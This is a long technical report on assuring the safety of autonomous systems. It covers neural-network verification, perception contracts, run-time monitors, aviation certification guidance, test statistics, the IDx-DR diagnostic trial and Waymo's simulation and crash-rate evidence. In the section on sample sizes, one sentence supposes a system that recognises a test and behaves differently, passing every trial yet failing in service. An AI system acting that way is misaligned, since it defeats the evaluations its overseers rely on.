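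A verifier is a program and can have bugs. One competitor, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, but the designers of that benchmark had removed cases where they could find a counterexample, so a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed. On other benchmarks the judges penalised ACT ten times for incorrect results or missing counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN once. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require proofs that a separate program can check, as Lean's kernel checks mathematical proofs. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months using Anthropic's Claude Code, came second and settled 3,108 questions without a penalty.

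### Robustness is not the same as safety

Most of the competition's questions about images concern local robustness. The verifier takes a photograph that the network classifies correctly and tries to prove that the network would classify every slightly altered version the same way. For the transformers, a slight alteration changes each colour value by at most 1/255 of its range. This specification doesn't require a definition of a pedestrian, because a person has already labelled the photograph.

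Local robustness is worth having, because a network is unreliable and perhaps easy to attack if invisible changes to an image can make it mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. But a proof about one photograph covers only images almost identical to it. It does not cover the same scene with the pedestrian in a different coat or two steps to the left. One benchmark for indoor robots considers movements of the camera itself, but only on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre.

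Robustness can also come with low accuracy. One network in the competition, trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255, classifies 83.5% of a standard set of small photographs correctly, and a verifier could certify 66.0% as both correct and robust. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures are 57.2% and 35.5%. A network can also be robust around an image it misclassifies, if it gives the same wrong answer for every nearby image.

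The ACAS Xu properties are closer to what a licensing authority needs. The networks' inputs are physical quantities, so an engineer can describe a dangerous region, such as all encounters where an aircraft is close and directly ahead, and state what the network must never advise there. The safety certificates in the table go further because they cover every state within the system's bounds. A successful proof shows that, under its controller, a system that starts in the certified safe region never leaves it. But these systems have only two to six state variables, none of which is an image.

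Some researchers extend such proofs to systems that use cameras by adding a second network that generates images. In one competition benchmark, the generator takes a distance and four numbers describing the surroundings, and draws a vehicle that far ahead. A verifier then checks whether the first network estimates the distance correctly from the image. The generator makes the specification easy to write, and the verifier α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 questions. However, the proof covers only images that the generator can draw, and a real camera may produce others.

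### Perception contracts

A vehicle can be safe without perfect perception. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares this to driving with an inaccurate speedometer. If the speedometer is never wrong by more than 5 miles per hour, a driver can avoid speeding by keeping the reading 5 miles per hour below the limit. Sayan Mitra and his colleagues at the University of Illinois apply this reasoning to vehicles that use neural networks to see.

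*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) studies an aircraft that lands using a camera. A neural network finds certain points on the runway in each image, and a second program uses them to estimate the aircraft's position and orientation. Li and colleagues considered this software far beyond what network verifiers could handle, but they had the flight controller and the equations of motion in a form they could analyse.

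A perception contract specifies, for each true state of the aircraft, a set of acceptable estimates. The set is a ball whose centre and radius depend on the state, so it can allow larger errors in some positions than in others. The contract must meet two conditions:

- Conformance: in every state and environment covered, the software's estimate falls within the set.
- Correctness: if the controller receives any estimates from those sets, even the least helpful ones, the aircraft stays within its required flight path.

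Together the two conditions imply that the real system is safe. To prove correctness, Li and colleagues computed a region containing every state the aircraft could reach under the contract and checked that the region stayed within the flight path. They could not prove conformance, so they estimated it statistically by sampling.

If n independent samples show a conformance rate of p̂, then with confidence 1 − δ the true rate p satisfies

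p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Li and colleagues wanted 99.9% confidence that the true conformance rate was at most one percentage point below the measured one. This requires about 34,500 samples, and they used 40,000. They measured a rate of 92.4%, which gives a lower bound of about 91.5% on the true rate. The formula strictly applies only to a contract chosen before sampling, but their algorithm fits the contract to its samples, so an assessor should ask for the rate to be measured again on fresh samples.

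| Claim about the landing system | What supports it |
|---|---|
| If every estimate conforms, the simulated aircraft stays on its required path | Proof |
| At least about 91.5% of estimates conform, under the conditions sampled | Statistics, at 99.9% confidence if the samples are fresh |
| Conditions in service will resemble those sampled | Judgement, until there is field evidence |

The theorem requires every estimate to conform, but the sampling shows only that most do. The 91.5% figure applies to individual estimates, and each landing involves many of them, so it is not the chance of a safe landing. Li and colleagues ran 30 further simulated landings, which produced about 30,000 estimates, and 98.6% of them conformed. An average of about 14 estimates per landing still broke the theorem's assumption.

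All 30 landings nevertheless stayed on the required path, although one left the region that the proof had computed. The controller evidently tolerates some errors that the contract does not allow. This is encouraging, but the evidence is experimental and limited to 30 landings, and the theorem does not explain it. Quanta Magazine presents the method as providing guarantees that testing cannot. In the same article, Mitra more carefully describes a "statistical guarantee as to whether (and to what degree)" a network meets its bounds.

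The method is probably most useful for finding the conditions that a licence should exclude. Li and colleagues began with a range of light levels and sun angles, and their algorithm repeatedly removed conditions in which it could not prove the landing safe. As expected, the network performed poorly in dim light, but the algorithm also removed a region with nearly normal light, because glare from the sun at certain angles made the runway too bright for the network. In 10 simulations under the excluded conditions, the aircraft left its required path 8 times.

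Li and colleagues acknowledge that these results depend on the distribution of conditions they sampled. They varied the ambient light and the sun's position in a simulator. A scratched lens or a newly painted runway could change the error rate without affecting the proof.

### Correcting perception during operation

A contract describes which estimates may arise from a given true state, but a moving vehicle has only the estimate. Miao and colleagues therefore reverse the contract to infer, from each estimate, the set of states the vehicle might be in, and the controller acts on the riskiest one. For example, if the camera's estimate puts the vehicle ahead 30 metres away but the true distance could be 20 to 40 metres, the controller acts as if the distance were 20 metres.

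Miao and colleagues tested this on simulated cars that kept their lane and followed other traffic in various kinds of weather. The original system violated its safety requirement in 45 scenarios. The correction prevented the violation in 33 of them, and journeys took only 2.8% longer on average. They link the other 12 violations to inferred sets of states that did not conform to the real system.

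To make the correction, Miao and colleagues use another neural network to infer the possible states, so protection from one learned component's errors depends on a second learned component. They rightly call the result a "semi-formal" guarantee. A stronger guarantee requires the part that protects the vehicle to be simple enough to prove correct.

### A proved controller in reserve

In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, a complex controller normally operates the machine and a simpler one serves as a backup. Engineers prove that the backup can keep the machine safe if it takes over in any state within a certain region. A run-time monitor switches to the backup before the complex controller can take the machine out of that region.

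The complex controller can then be a neural network that nobody understands. The proof does not depend on the network, because the monitor blocks any action that would make recovery impossible. The braking rule for the delivery robot works in the same way, since it limits when the robot may accelerate, whichever controller is driving it. Sha gave the practical example of the Boeing 777, whose new flight-control software had a backup controller based on the control laws of the older 747.

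A monitor built this way still relies on the model used in the proof. ModelPlex, a method Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer published in 2014, derives a test from that model and applies it to successive sensor readings during operation to check the model against reality. If the model allows the machine's latest movement, the theorem still applies to it; otherwise, the monitor triggers the fallback. Because the method also produces a proof that the test is correct, engineers do not have to translate the model's assumptions into monitoring code by hand.

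Such a check may come too late, because a monitor can detect weak brakes only once the vehicle is braking, by comparing the expected loss of speed with the actual loss. ModelPlex can also generate monitors that predict one step ahead and allow for disturbances up to a stated size. These monitors provide a margin for small departures from the model, but not for a sudden loss of braking.

In aviation, the standard ASTM F3269 describes a similar arrangement called run-time assurance, in which a trusted monitor and recovery function limit the behavior of a complex function that engineers cannot assure by conventional means. ASTM first issued the standard in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and revised it in 2021. The 2021 version also includes a component that checks incoming data before the monitor uses it.

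### When the monitor's sensors are wrong

Even if the monitor's code is perfect, the proof guarantees safety only when the sensor's readings are accurate. If the sensor reports an obstacle 30 metres away when the true distance is 15, the monitor will ensure only that the vehicle can stop within 30 metres, and the vehicle may hit the obstacle. As with the delivery robot, a safety margin can cover the sensor's largest known error, but no finite margin is enough if the sensor can miss the obstacle altogether.

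A monitor that gets its list of objects from the main neural network will approve a path that hits any object the network has missed. Giving the monitor a separate radar would help, provided the radar doesn't fail in the same situations as the camera. Experiments and field evidence are again needed to measure how often both fail together.

The fallback also needs its own safety argument. Stopping is often a reasonable choice for a delivery robot, but a drone in a mine can't just switch off. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of a workshop organised by Marie Farrell and colleagues, describes an inspection drone that must retrace its path and land if it loses its signal underground, where there is no GPS. While escaping one hazard, it could hit the mine's walls or equipment and, in the worst case, cause a fire or explosion.

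### Who monitors the monitor?

When a test oracle works well in development, engineers can build it into the finished machine and have it trigger a repair. Tate and colleagues warn that the oracle then becomes part of the system under test, so testing requires a new standard of acceptable behaviour and a new, independent oracle.

Their example is a bug in the Boeing 787's ADS-B equipment, which broadcasts an aircraft's position to air traffic control and other aircraft. The software has to identify where each packet of data begins and ends. The developers wrote a routine to detect and handle misaligned packets, but they set no standard for its performance and nobody monitored it during testing. So they didn't know how often packets were misaligned or how long the system took to recover.

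The same thing could happen with a neural network and a proved fallback. If the fallback takes over unnoticed several times a day, the vehicle's excellent safety record will hide the network's faults. An authority should therefore require a log of every intervention, with its cause and recovery time, and set a limit on their number. A rising number would be an early warning that conditions have changed or that the network is getting worse.

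Testers can also cause faults deliberately to see whether the monitor reacts. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a robot arm designed to grasp space debris, for which engineers wrote 20 formal requirements. They checked the system partly by proof and partly with run-time monitors, which detected faults that the engineers had injected. In the experiments, the limitations of the physical hardware also affected some requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation.

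### What aviation authorities ask for

Conventional certification of aircraft software relies heavily on traceability, meaning that engineers can link each part of the code to a requirement. This doesn't work for a neural network, because no individual weight corresponds to a requirement such as "detect the runway". Authorities are therefore developing different criteria for learned components.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has produced some of the most detailed guidance. Its 2024 concept paper covers machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them. EASA asks for "learning assurance" in place of traceability to individual lines of code, which is evidence that the training data represent the operating domain, that the developer controlled the training process, and that the finished network performs adequately on unseen data. EASA accepts that these measures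 may leave some risk, which the developer must reduce by other means, such as monitoring the network and switching to a conventional backup. In November 2025 EASA began turning this approach into regulatory material with a formal proposal on trustworthy AI, which it opened for public comment.

In a 2024 roadmap, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn in the air. It proposes to proceed incrementally, starting with applications where failure would do less harm. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for the industry, have been working together since 2019 on a process for developing and certifying aircraft products that use machine learning. Their document is numbered ARP6983 and ED-324.

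Formal verification so far has a modest place in this approach. Collins Aerospace, which worked with EASA on a 2023 report about formal methods for learned components, supplied the verification competition with a set of networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. An engineer can write useful specifications for these networks, for example that the estimate must fall within a given range when certain sensor readings do. Ladner and colleagues report that seven tools settled all 62 questions in 2026, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples.

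## Controlled experiments: design, sample size and simulation

When EASA asks for evidence that a network performs adequately on unseen data, it is asking for an experiment. In an experiment, the tester chooses the conditions, so they can create a danger that a car might encounter once in years of driving, then repeat it with one detail changed.

### From a scenario to a score

Testers usually start with a description in words and make it more exact. *SCEML* (Schütt, Braun and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that turns right at a junction while a cyclist crosses the street the car is entering. That description is a functional scenario. A logical scenario gives each quantity a range, such as a speed of 1 to 2 metres per second for the car and 0.8 to 1.2 for the bicycle. A concrete scenario fixes every value, which is necessary before a simulator or a test track can run it. Since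 one logical scenario contains a vast number of concrete ones, the tester needs a rule for picking values from the ranges.

The next step is to define the test oracle. Tate and colleagues divide an oracle into a standard of desirable behaviour, a method of comparing the system's behaviour with that standard, and a way of expressing the result. They loosely call these "the answer key", "the grader" and "the score". The standard doesn't have to specify the ideal action. It may be hard to choose a good path across rough ground, but it is easy to see afterwards that a robot has got stuck. The tester should settle all three parts before the trial, because anyone who has seen the results can find a standard that the system meets.

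Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) worked through such a trial from start to finish in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. They tested Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, on a right turn during which a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. They varied how long the pedestrian waited before setting off (7 to 15 seconds), how far they walked before hesitating (4 to 7 metres) and how long they hesitated (1 to 3 seconds). The standard required the centre of the car to stay more than 2.5 metres from the centre of the pedestrian. A program checked this at every moment, and the score was the smallest distance minus 2.5 metres, so a negative score meant a violation.

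Track tests revealed a flaw in this score. The one run in which the car hit the pedestrian dummy scored −0.44, while a run without a collision scored −0.92. An assessor who had only the scores would have ranked the collision as the milder event. A car is longer than it is wide, so a pedestrian standing beside the door can be nearer to its centre than one touching the front bumper. Fremont and colleagues also classified the violations by eye, and planned to measure from surface to surface in future.

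### What the instruments must record

The cause of a failure affects how far a tester can rely on the successful trials. Suppose the drone in Tate's example hits the tree on one of 1,000 test flights. If its camera failed to pick out the trunk against a dark hillside, the successful flights in similar light are suspect too, because the drone may have failed to detect other trees that were not in its path. If it detected the trunk but classified it as a shadow, the camera worked and the training data need more trees. If it recognised the tree but planned a path too close to it, it could also hit buildings and pylons, in any light.

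The tester therefore has to log what passes between the system's parts: the raw sensor data, the list of detected objects, their predicted movements and the chosen path. The objects' true positions must come from equipment that does not rely on the system's perception. Otherwise a tree that the drone missed will also be missing from the log.

Fremont and colleagues replayed their logs to look for the causes of six unsafe runs on the track. In the run that ended in a collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another, it detected the pedestrian but wrongly predicted that they would walk around the car. In the other four, it kept switching between giving way and overtaking. These diagnoses are hypotheses, but if they are right, better detection would have addressed only one of the six.

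### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose a system fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. It passes one trial with probability 1 − p and n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A system that fails more often is even less likely to get through. A tester who wants confidence c that the failure rate is below p must therefore choose n so that

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − c

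Taking logarithms of both sides gives the zero-failure rule, in which the tester rounds n up to a whole number:

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

To show with 95% confidence that failures are rarer than 1 in 1,000, a tester needs 2,995 trials without a failure (ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2, rounded up).

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
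| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The 95% means that a system with a failure rate of at least 1 in 1,000 trials has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It is not the probability that a system that passes is good enough, which also depends on what the assessor had reason to believe beforehand.

The rule can also reject good systems. A system that fails only 1 trial in 10,000, a tenth of the allowed rate, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trials. A tester can reduce this risk by planning 4,742 trials and accepting one failure, which gives the same 95% confidence. But the tester has to choose the plan in advance. If the tester plans 2,995 trials with no failures, sees one and then extends the test to 4,742, the system has had two chances to pass, and the confidence drops to about 92%.

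The derivation assumes independent trials, but repeated simulations often aren't independent. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, ran the same software through their simulated tests about ten times, and the results barely changed. Rerunning a scenario in such a simulator adds almost no evidence. If a tester runs 299 scenarios ten times each without a failure, the 2,990 results support a claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100, not 1 in 1,000.

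The rule also assumes that p stays the same throughout, so the count applies to only one version of the software. A repair may remove one fault and introduce another. After a change, the tester must restart the count from zero or argue separately that the change cannot affect the earlier results.

The scenarios must also come from the operational profile, which describes how often each kind of situation arises in real use. Suppose a tester spreads 3,000 trials evenly over 100 kinds of situation, 30 for each. One kind makes up a fifth of real driving, and the car fails in 1 of every 100 such situations and in no others. The car's failure rate in real use is therefore 1 in 500, twice the limit, yet it has a 74% chance of passing all 3,000 trials.

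Finally, the system has to behave in the test as it would in use. A system that can recognise a test and behaves differently in it could pass every trial and still fail in service.

### A clinical trial of an autonomous system

Medicine has long experience of designing trials that are hard to manipulate, and the 2017 trial of IDx-DR applied it to an autonomous system. IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina and decides, without a doctor reading them, whether a person with diabetes has more than mild diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that the trial enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites in the United States. The clinics' own staff, who had never photographed an eye before, operated the system after four hours of training, so the trial resembled the use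 its maker wanted authorised.

The company paid for the trial but could not adjust the system during it. An outside firm locked the software beforehand and prevented the company from accessing the images and results. A specialist reading centre in Wisconsin supplied the reference grades for judging IDx-DR. Expert photographers took wider, three-dimensional images of the same eyes, and three readers at the centre graded them by majority vote without seeing IDx-DR's results.

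The trial measured sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the system detects, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the system clears. To succeed, the trial had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The statisticians expected true values of at least 85% and 82.5%, and calculated that they needed 149 people with the disease and 682 without it for at least an 85% chance of success. Partway through, the researchers followed a plan written in advance and began to seek out people with high blood sugar to find enough cases.

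In the 819 people with complete results, IDx-DR detected 173 of 198 cases and cleared 556 of the 621 people without the disease. After the planned statistical adjustments, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%. Abràmoff and colleagues write that the system exceeded endpoints of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The central estimate of sensitivity is above 85%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%. The trial therefore gives strong evidence that sensitivity is above 75%, but not that it is above 85%.

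The search for extra cases may also have raised the system's measured sensitivity. It supplied 101 of the 198 cases and was meant to bring in more severe disease, which IDx-DR detects more easily. The system found 37 of the 38 cases that threatened the patient's sight and 136 of the other 160, or 85%. The analysis corrected specificity but not sensitivity for the change in recruitment, so sensitivity could be lower in a clinic with mostly milder cases.

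Abràmoff and colleagues dealt more thoroughly with missing results. Forty participants had no complete grading from the reading centre. Even if IDx-DR had been wrong about all of them, sensitivity would have been 80.7%, with an interval above 75%. The system rejected the photographs of another 33 people as too poor, and ten of these people had the disease. Rejecting photographs is safe if the clinic sends such patients to an eye specialist but not if it sends them home, so an authority would need to specify what happens to them.

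An almost identical system had a sensitivity of 97% in the laboratory. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to less experienced photographers, a reference standard that drew on better images, and a less selected group of patients. An authority that had relied on the laboratory result would have expected the system to miss 3% of cases, but it missed about 13% in the clinics. As a human baseline, the paper cites earlier studies in which ophthalmologists detected 33% to 73% of cases by the same grading scale. Those doctors examined different patients, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

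In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR (now called LumineticsCore), the first autonomous diagnostic AI it had authorised in any field of medicine. *Artificial intelligence in managing retinal disease* gives a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 88% for a competitor, EyeArt, but these figures come from a separate study, so they don't establish that EyeArt is better. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* found that IDx-DR's sensitivity and specificity both fell when the analysis included patients for whom the system had no usable image. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* points out that most studies measure diagnostic accuracy and not whether patients keep their sight. Larger trials of the same kind would not fill that gap.

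### A car against an attentive driver

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, compares its software with a simulated driver because no reading centre can grade an emergency stop. The model represents a sober driver who always watches the danger, as no human does. Waymo fitted the model's reaction times to recordings of people who were looking at the road when a conflict began. The model can brake, or brake while swerving to either side, and the testers count whichever response has the best outcome.

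*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) tested the Waymo software and the model driver in reconstructions of real crashes. Waymo first released the study in 2022, so its results predate the current software. The researchers started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm, which did not know the purpose of the work, reconstructed 91 of them from police reports, photographs and other records. Excluding unsuitable vehicles and roads left 72 crashes, in which the simulated Waymo car could take the place of 91 drivers.

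In 52 of these roles, the original driver had made the surprising move that led to the crash, and the Waymo car never made that move. In the other 39, the Waymo car had to respond to someone else's move. It avoided 20 of those crashes by ordinary careful driving, and in three another vehicle hit it from behind. The remaining 16 required emergency braking or steering. To isolate the emergency response, Scanlon and colleagues gave the model driver the Waymo car's speed and position at the start of each of these conflicts.

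| Result in the 16 emergencies | Waymo software | Attentive-driver model |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes prevented | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

The difference of two crashes is weak evidence, because if neither driver were better, two such cases would both favour the same driver half the time. The six cases in which at least one driver crashed are more informative. The Waymo car had the lower injury risk in all six, mainly because it responded earlier.

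The choice of crashes limits what either result can establish, because a record of human crashes contains only the mistakes that people make. Avoiding all 52 of the original errors is good evidence that the car does not run red lights or wander out of its lane as those drivers did, but it is not evidence about mistakes that only a machine would make. Waymo also built the car, the simulator and the model driver, so an authority would have reason to want someone else to repeat the work.

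Before Waymo began driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Kusano and colleagues used the same baseline in a much larger programme of over 13,000 simulated scenarios. These were divided into 35 groups, such as vehicles cutting across the car's path. The software had to do at least as well as the model driver on both collisions and serious injuries in every group, so that good results with other cars could not offset bad ones with cyclists. The software met this standard.

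The testers favoured scenarios of moderate difficulty, because a scenario in which the model driver always or never avoids a collision cannot distinguish a fast response from a slow one. This choice makes the comparison more sensitive, but the programme becomes less likely to catch a machine failing where any attentive person would succeed. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on Waymo's other tests to catch such failures.

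They also describe a case in which the software drove more cautiously but scored worse. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, a new version had more simulated collisions than the old one. The old version had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder. Waymo accepted the change because the group still met the standard. The decision is defensible, but engineers who discount a score after seeing it are in effect revising the oracle, so an authority should ask for their reasons.

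### Making rare dangers common

Waymo's 13,000 scenarios carry no weights for how often they occur in traffic, so even a perfect result would not give a crash rate. Accelerated testing adds such weights. The tester makes dangerous situations much more common than they are in reality and then counts each failure as correspondingly less. Statisticians call the method importance sampling. If a scenario x has probability P(x) in real use and Q(x) in the test, the estimated failure rate over n trials is

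(1/n) × the sum of P(x)/Q(x) over all trials that failed

Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously in 1 of every 10,000 real scenarios, and the car fails in 1 in 100 of these cases, so it fails once per million scenarios. With ordinary sampling, it takes ten million scenarios to produce about ten failures. If the tester makes half of all trials dangerous cut-ins, 2,000 trials produce about as many. To correct for the extra cut-ins, the tester weights each failure by 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. Ten failures in 2,000 trials then give the same failure rate of one in a million.

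Real traffic has too many interacting vehicles to write a good Q by hand. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023), Feng and colleagues used driving data to train simulated vehicles to choose when to make a hostile manoeuvre. They removed uneventful moments from the training data, because these make up nearly all driving and teach a learning program little about crashes. They then drove a real automated car around test tracks while its software received simulated traffic along with data from the physical road. They reported evaluations 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with natural traffic. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) continues this work with adaptive test environments.

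The gain depends on knowing P. If dangerous cut-ins are twice as common as the tester thinks, the true failure rate from them is twice the estimate. The gain also depends on knowing roughly which scenarios are dangerous. In the example, only 1,000 trials cover everything other than cut-ins. A fault that causes a failure in 1 of every 1,000 ordinary scenarios has a 37% chance of never appearing in those trials, although it would cause about a thousand times as many failures on the road as the cut-ins do.

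### From the simulator to the track

All these savings rely on simulated results matching real ones. To test this, Fremont and colleagues built a detailed digital copy of a test track in Concord, California. They ran 1,294 simulated versions of the hesitating-pedestrian scenario, and about 2% broke the 2.5-metre rule. They then picked seven of these cases and ran them on the real track, for a total of 23 runs.

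| Simulated result | Track runs | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 10 | 1 |
| Safe by a wide margin | 5 | 0 |

So of the track runs where the simulator had predicted danger, 62.5% were unsafe, and of those where it had not, 93.3% were safe. The simulator was useful for deciding what to test, because about eight people need half a day to set up a track test and another half-day to complete 25 runs. But the percentages are very rough estimates of its accuracy. The 62.5% comes from eight runs, which were not independent because they repeated two cases. Even if they had been independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 24% to 91%.

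Individual track runs could differ greatly from their simulations. In one case the simulated car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, but on the track the gap once shrank to 1.94 metres. Some of the difference arose because a person had to start the dummy by hand at the end of a countdown. Fremont and colleagues therefore simulated four of the runs again, using values measured on the track. The paths still differed by 5 to 11 metres or seconds at their worst points. They concluded that the simulator alone was not accurate enough to guarantee anything about the real car.

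That experiment used driving software from January 2019, and simulators have improved since. By 2022 Waymo was building most of its simulated scenarios from sensor recordings made on test tracks. Before each new driverless launch, it repeated about 70 scenarios on a track with the same software. The simulator had to predict at least as many collisions as occurred on the track, and in most scenarios the simulated car had to be level with or ahead of the real car.

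A simulator that errs towards predicting collisions is a sensible choice for a safety test, but this check compares only totals, so a simulator could predict collisions in the wrong scenarios and still pass. The check also uses only soft targets, such as dummy pedestrians and cyclists, because the car has to keep driving even if it is about to hit something. It therefore did not cover conflicts with other vehicles, which made up 52% of Waymo's scenarios.

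### The dispute over scenario-based testing

Researchers argue for testing by scenario partly because demonstrating safety on real roads would be slow and dangerous. Schütt and colleagues cite an estimate that a fleet of 100 cars would have to drive for 225 years to demonstrate a lower failure rate than human drivers', and would have to start again whenever the software changed. Ničković (2026), in *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic*, adds that exhaustive testing on real roads is dangerous, and treats simulation as essential for examining rare situations safely. Kusano and colleagues value a fixed set of scenarios because engineers can run it on every new release and see what has improved or got worse.

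Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, accept that scenario-based testing is useful but argue that it lacks a defensible rule for when to stop. Testers often stop when they have covered a certain share of the possible scenarios, but that share depends on a partly arbitrary choice of how finely to divide continuous quantities such as speed. Even 100% coverage doesn't give a probability of crashing, so the authority doesn't know how much risk remains.

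Waymo's own figures support the concern about coverage. Kusano and colleagues reviewed 419 simulated collisions based on moments when a test driver had taken over on the road. The existing library had no equivalent for 106 of them (25%), including 46 that involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unexpected ways. Waymo added the missing scenarios, as the process intends. But since the library lacked a quarter of these cases, there is little reason to assume it will cover all of the next set.

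Zhao and colleagues also question whether scenario-based testing is always the better way to find faults. They cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of bugs each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation on average. A method could find many such bugs without making the system noticeably safer. Ordinary driving finds faults in proportion to how often they cause failures.

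They compare random testing with scenario-based testing using a simple model in which a single fault causes all failures and is repaired perfectly once found. If the fault causes a failure in a fraction q of real scenarios, t random scenarios miss it with probability (1 − q)ᵗ. In scenario-based testing, the tester divides the domain into categories and runs a set number of tests in each. If the fault affects only one category, and a test there reveals it with probability d, k tests in that category miss it with probability (1 − d)ᵏ.

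Suppose q is 1 in 10,000 and the tester can afford 10,000 trials, which scenario-based testing divides equally among 100 categories. The better method depends on how common the affected category is in real driving:

| Affected category's share of real driving | Chance that one test there reveals the fault | Scenario-based testing misses it | Random driving misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.003% | 37% |
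| 20% | 0.05% | 95% | 37% |

Scenario-based testing is far better than ordinary driving at finding a fault in a rare situation, because it runs 1% of its trials there instead of 0.1%. It does badly with a fault that appears only occasionally in a common situation, because that situation also gets just 1% of the trials. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither method is always superior. Real testers do better than dividing trials equally when they know where faults are likely, but the model gives a reason for not using all the trials on unusual dangers.

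The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they mostly defend different claims. Kusano and colleagues' programme supports the claim that the car responds at least as well as an attentive driver in the emergencies tested, and they say it does not aim to estimate a crash rate. Zhao and colleagues accept that scenario-based tests can yield a failure rate if the tester knows how often each category of scenario occurs and how concrete scenarios are distributed within it. An authority that wants a rate should ask for those figures and should not treat a list of passed scenarios as a rate.

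If the tests are simulated, the authority also needs evidence that the simulator's results match those on the road. Zhao and colleagues propose running a limited number of real scenarios and accepting the simulator only if its estimated failure rate is within a set margin of the real one, at a set level of confidence. In their made-up example, 500 road scenarios produce 17 near misses, a rate of 3.4%, and 2,000 simulated ones produce 45, or 2.25%. The tester wants 95% confidence that the estimates agree to within two percentage points, but these results give only 83%. After improvements, the simulator gives a rate of 2.9% and passes. The tester then runs 50,000 simulated scenarios and obtains a 95% interval of 2.69% to 2.98% for the rate.

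That narrow interval applies only to the rate in the simulator. The rate on the road could differ by up to two percentage points, so it could be below 1% or close to 5%, and more simulation cannot reduce this uncertainty. Engineers might also adjust the simulator until it matches those 500 scenarios, so a new set of road results should decide whether the simulator passes.

Zhao and colleagues recognise that the proposal is harder to apply to crashes than to near misses. A sample of 500 road scenarios will normally contain no crashes, so a simulator that wrongly predicts none will match it perfectly. They suggest combining the comparison with evidence about the simulator's physical models and how well its developers built it, and repeating the comparison as the deployed vehicles produce more data.

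## Evidence from operation: rates, comparisons and their weaknesses

Once a fleet drives millions of miles a week, it has enough crashes for an analyst to estimate the crash rate without a simulator. The estimate still depends on what counts as a crash and how far the fleet drove, and any comparison with human drivers depends on which drivers the analyst chooses.

### From a record to a rate

The analyst counts the events and divides by the exposure, which is usually miles for a car, engine hours for an aircraft and examinations for a medical device. Chance affects the count, so a fleet that was equally safe the following year would probably have a slightly different number of crashes. The analyst therefore puts an interval around the rate, usually with the Poisson distribution. If a fleet should have m events on average, the probability of exactly k events is

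e⁻ᵐ × mᵏ / k!

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, according to the company's Safety Impact page. The published rates and reductions imply three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, or 1.1 per 100 million miles.

The upper end of a 95% interval is the average number of such crashes at which a fleet would have three or fewer only 2.5% of the time, which is 8.77. The lower end is the average at which it would have three or more only 2.5% of the time, which is 0.62. Dividing both by the mileage gives an interval of 0.23 to 3.2 crashes per 100 million miles. The benchmark for human drivers on similar streets is about 21 per 100 million miles, which would have meant 58 crashes over the same distance. Chance alone can't plausibly explain the difference, even though three is a small count.

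The calculation assumes that one event does not make another more likely, and a fleet running the same software can violate this assumption. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes 13 occasions when its cars drove into freeway construction zones. One was on 11 April, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. Treating these as 13 independent events would give an interval that was much too narrow, because there may have been only three separate failures.

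### Choosing a benchmark

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides incidents from a public database by autonomous miles and gets 1.67 per million miles. The national figure for human drivers is about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. The two rates look similar, but comparing them can mislead because the incidents come from several jurisdictions and the miles only from California. The incidents also include near misses and software anomalies, which police would not record. The paper urges caution for these reasons.

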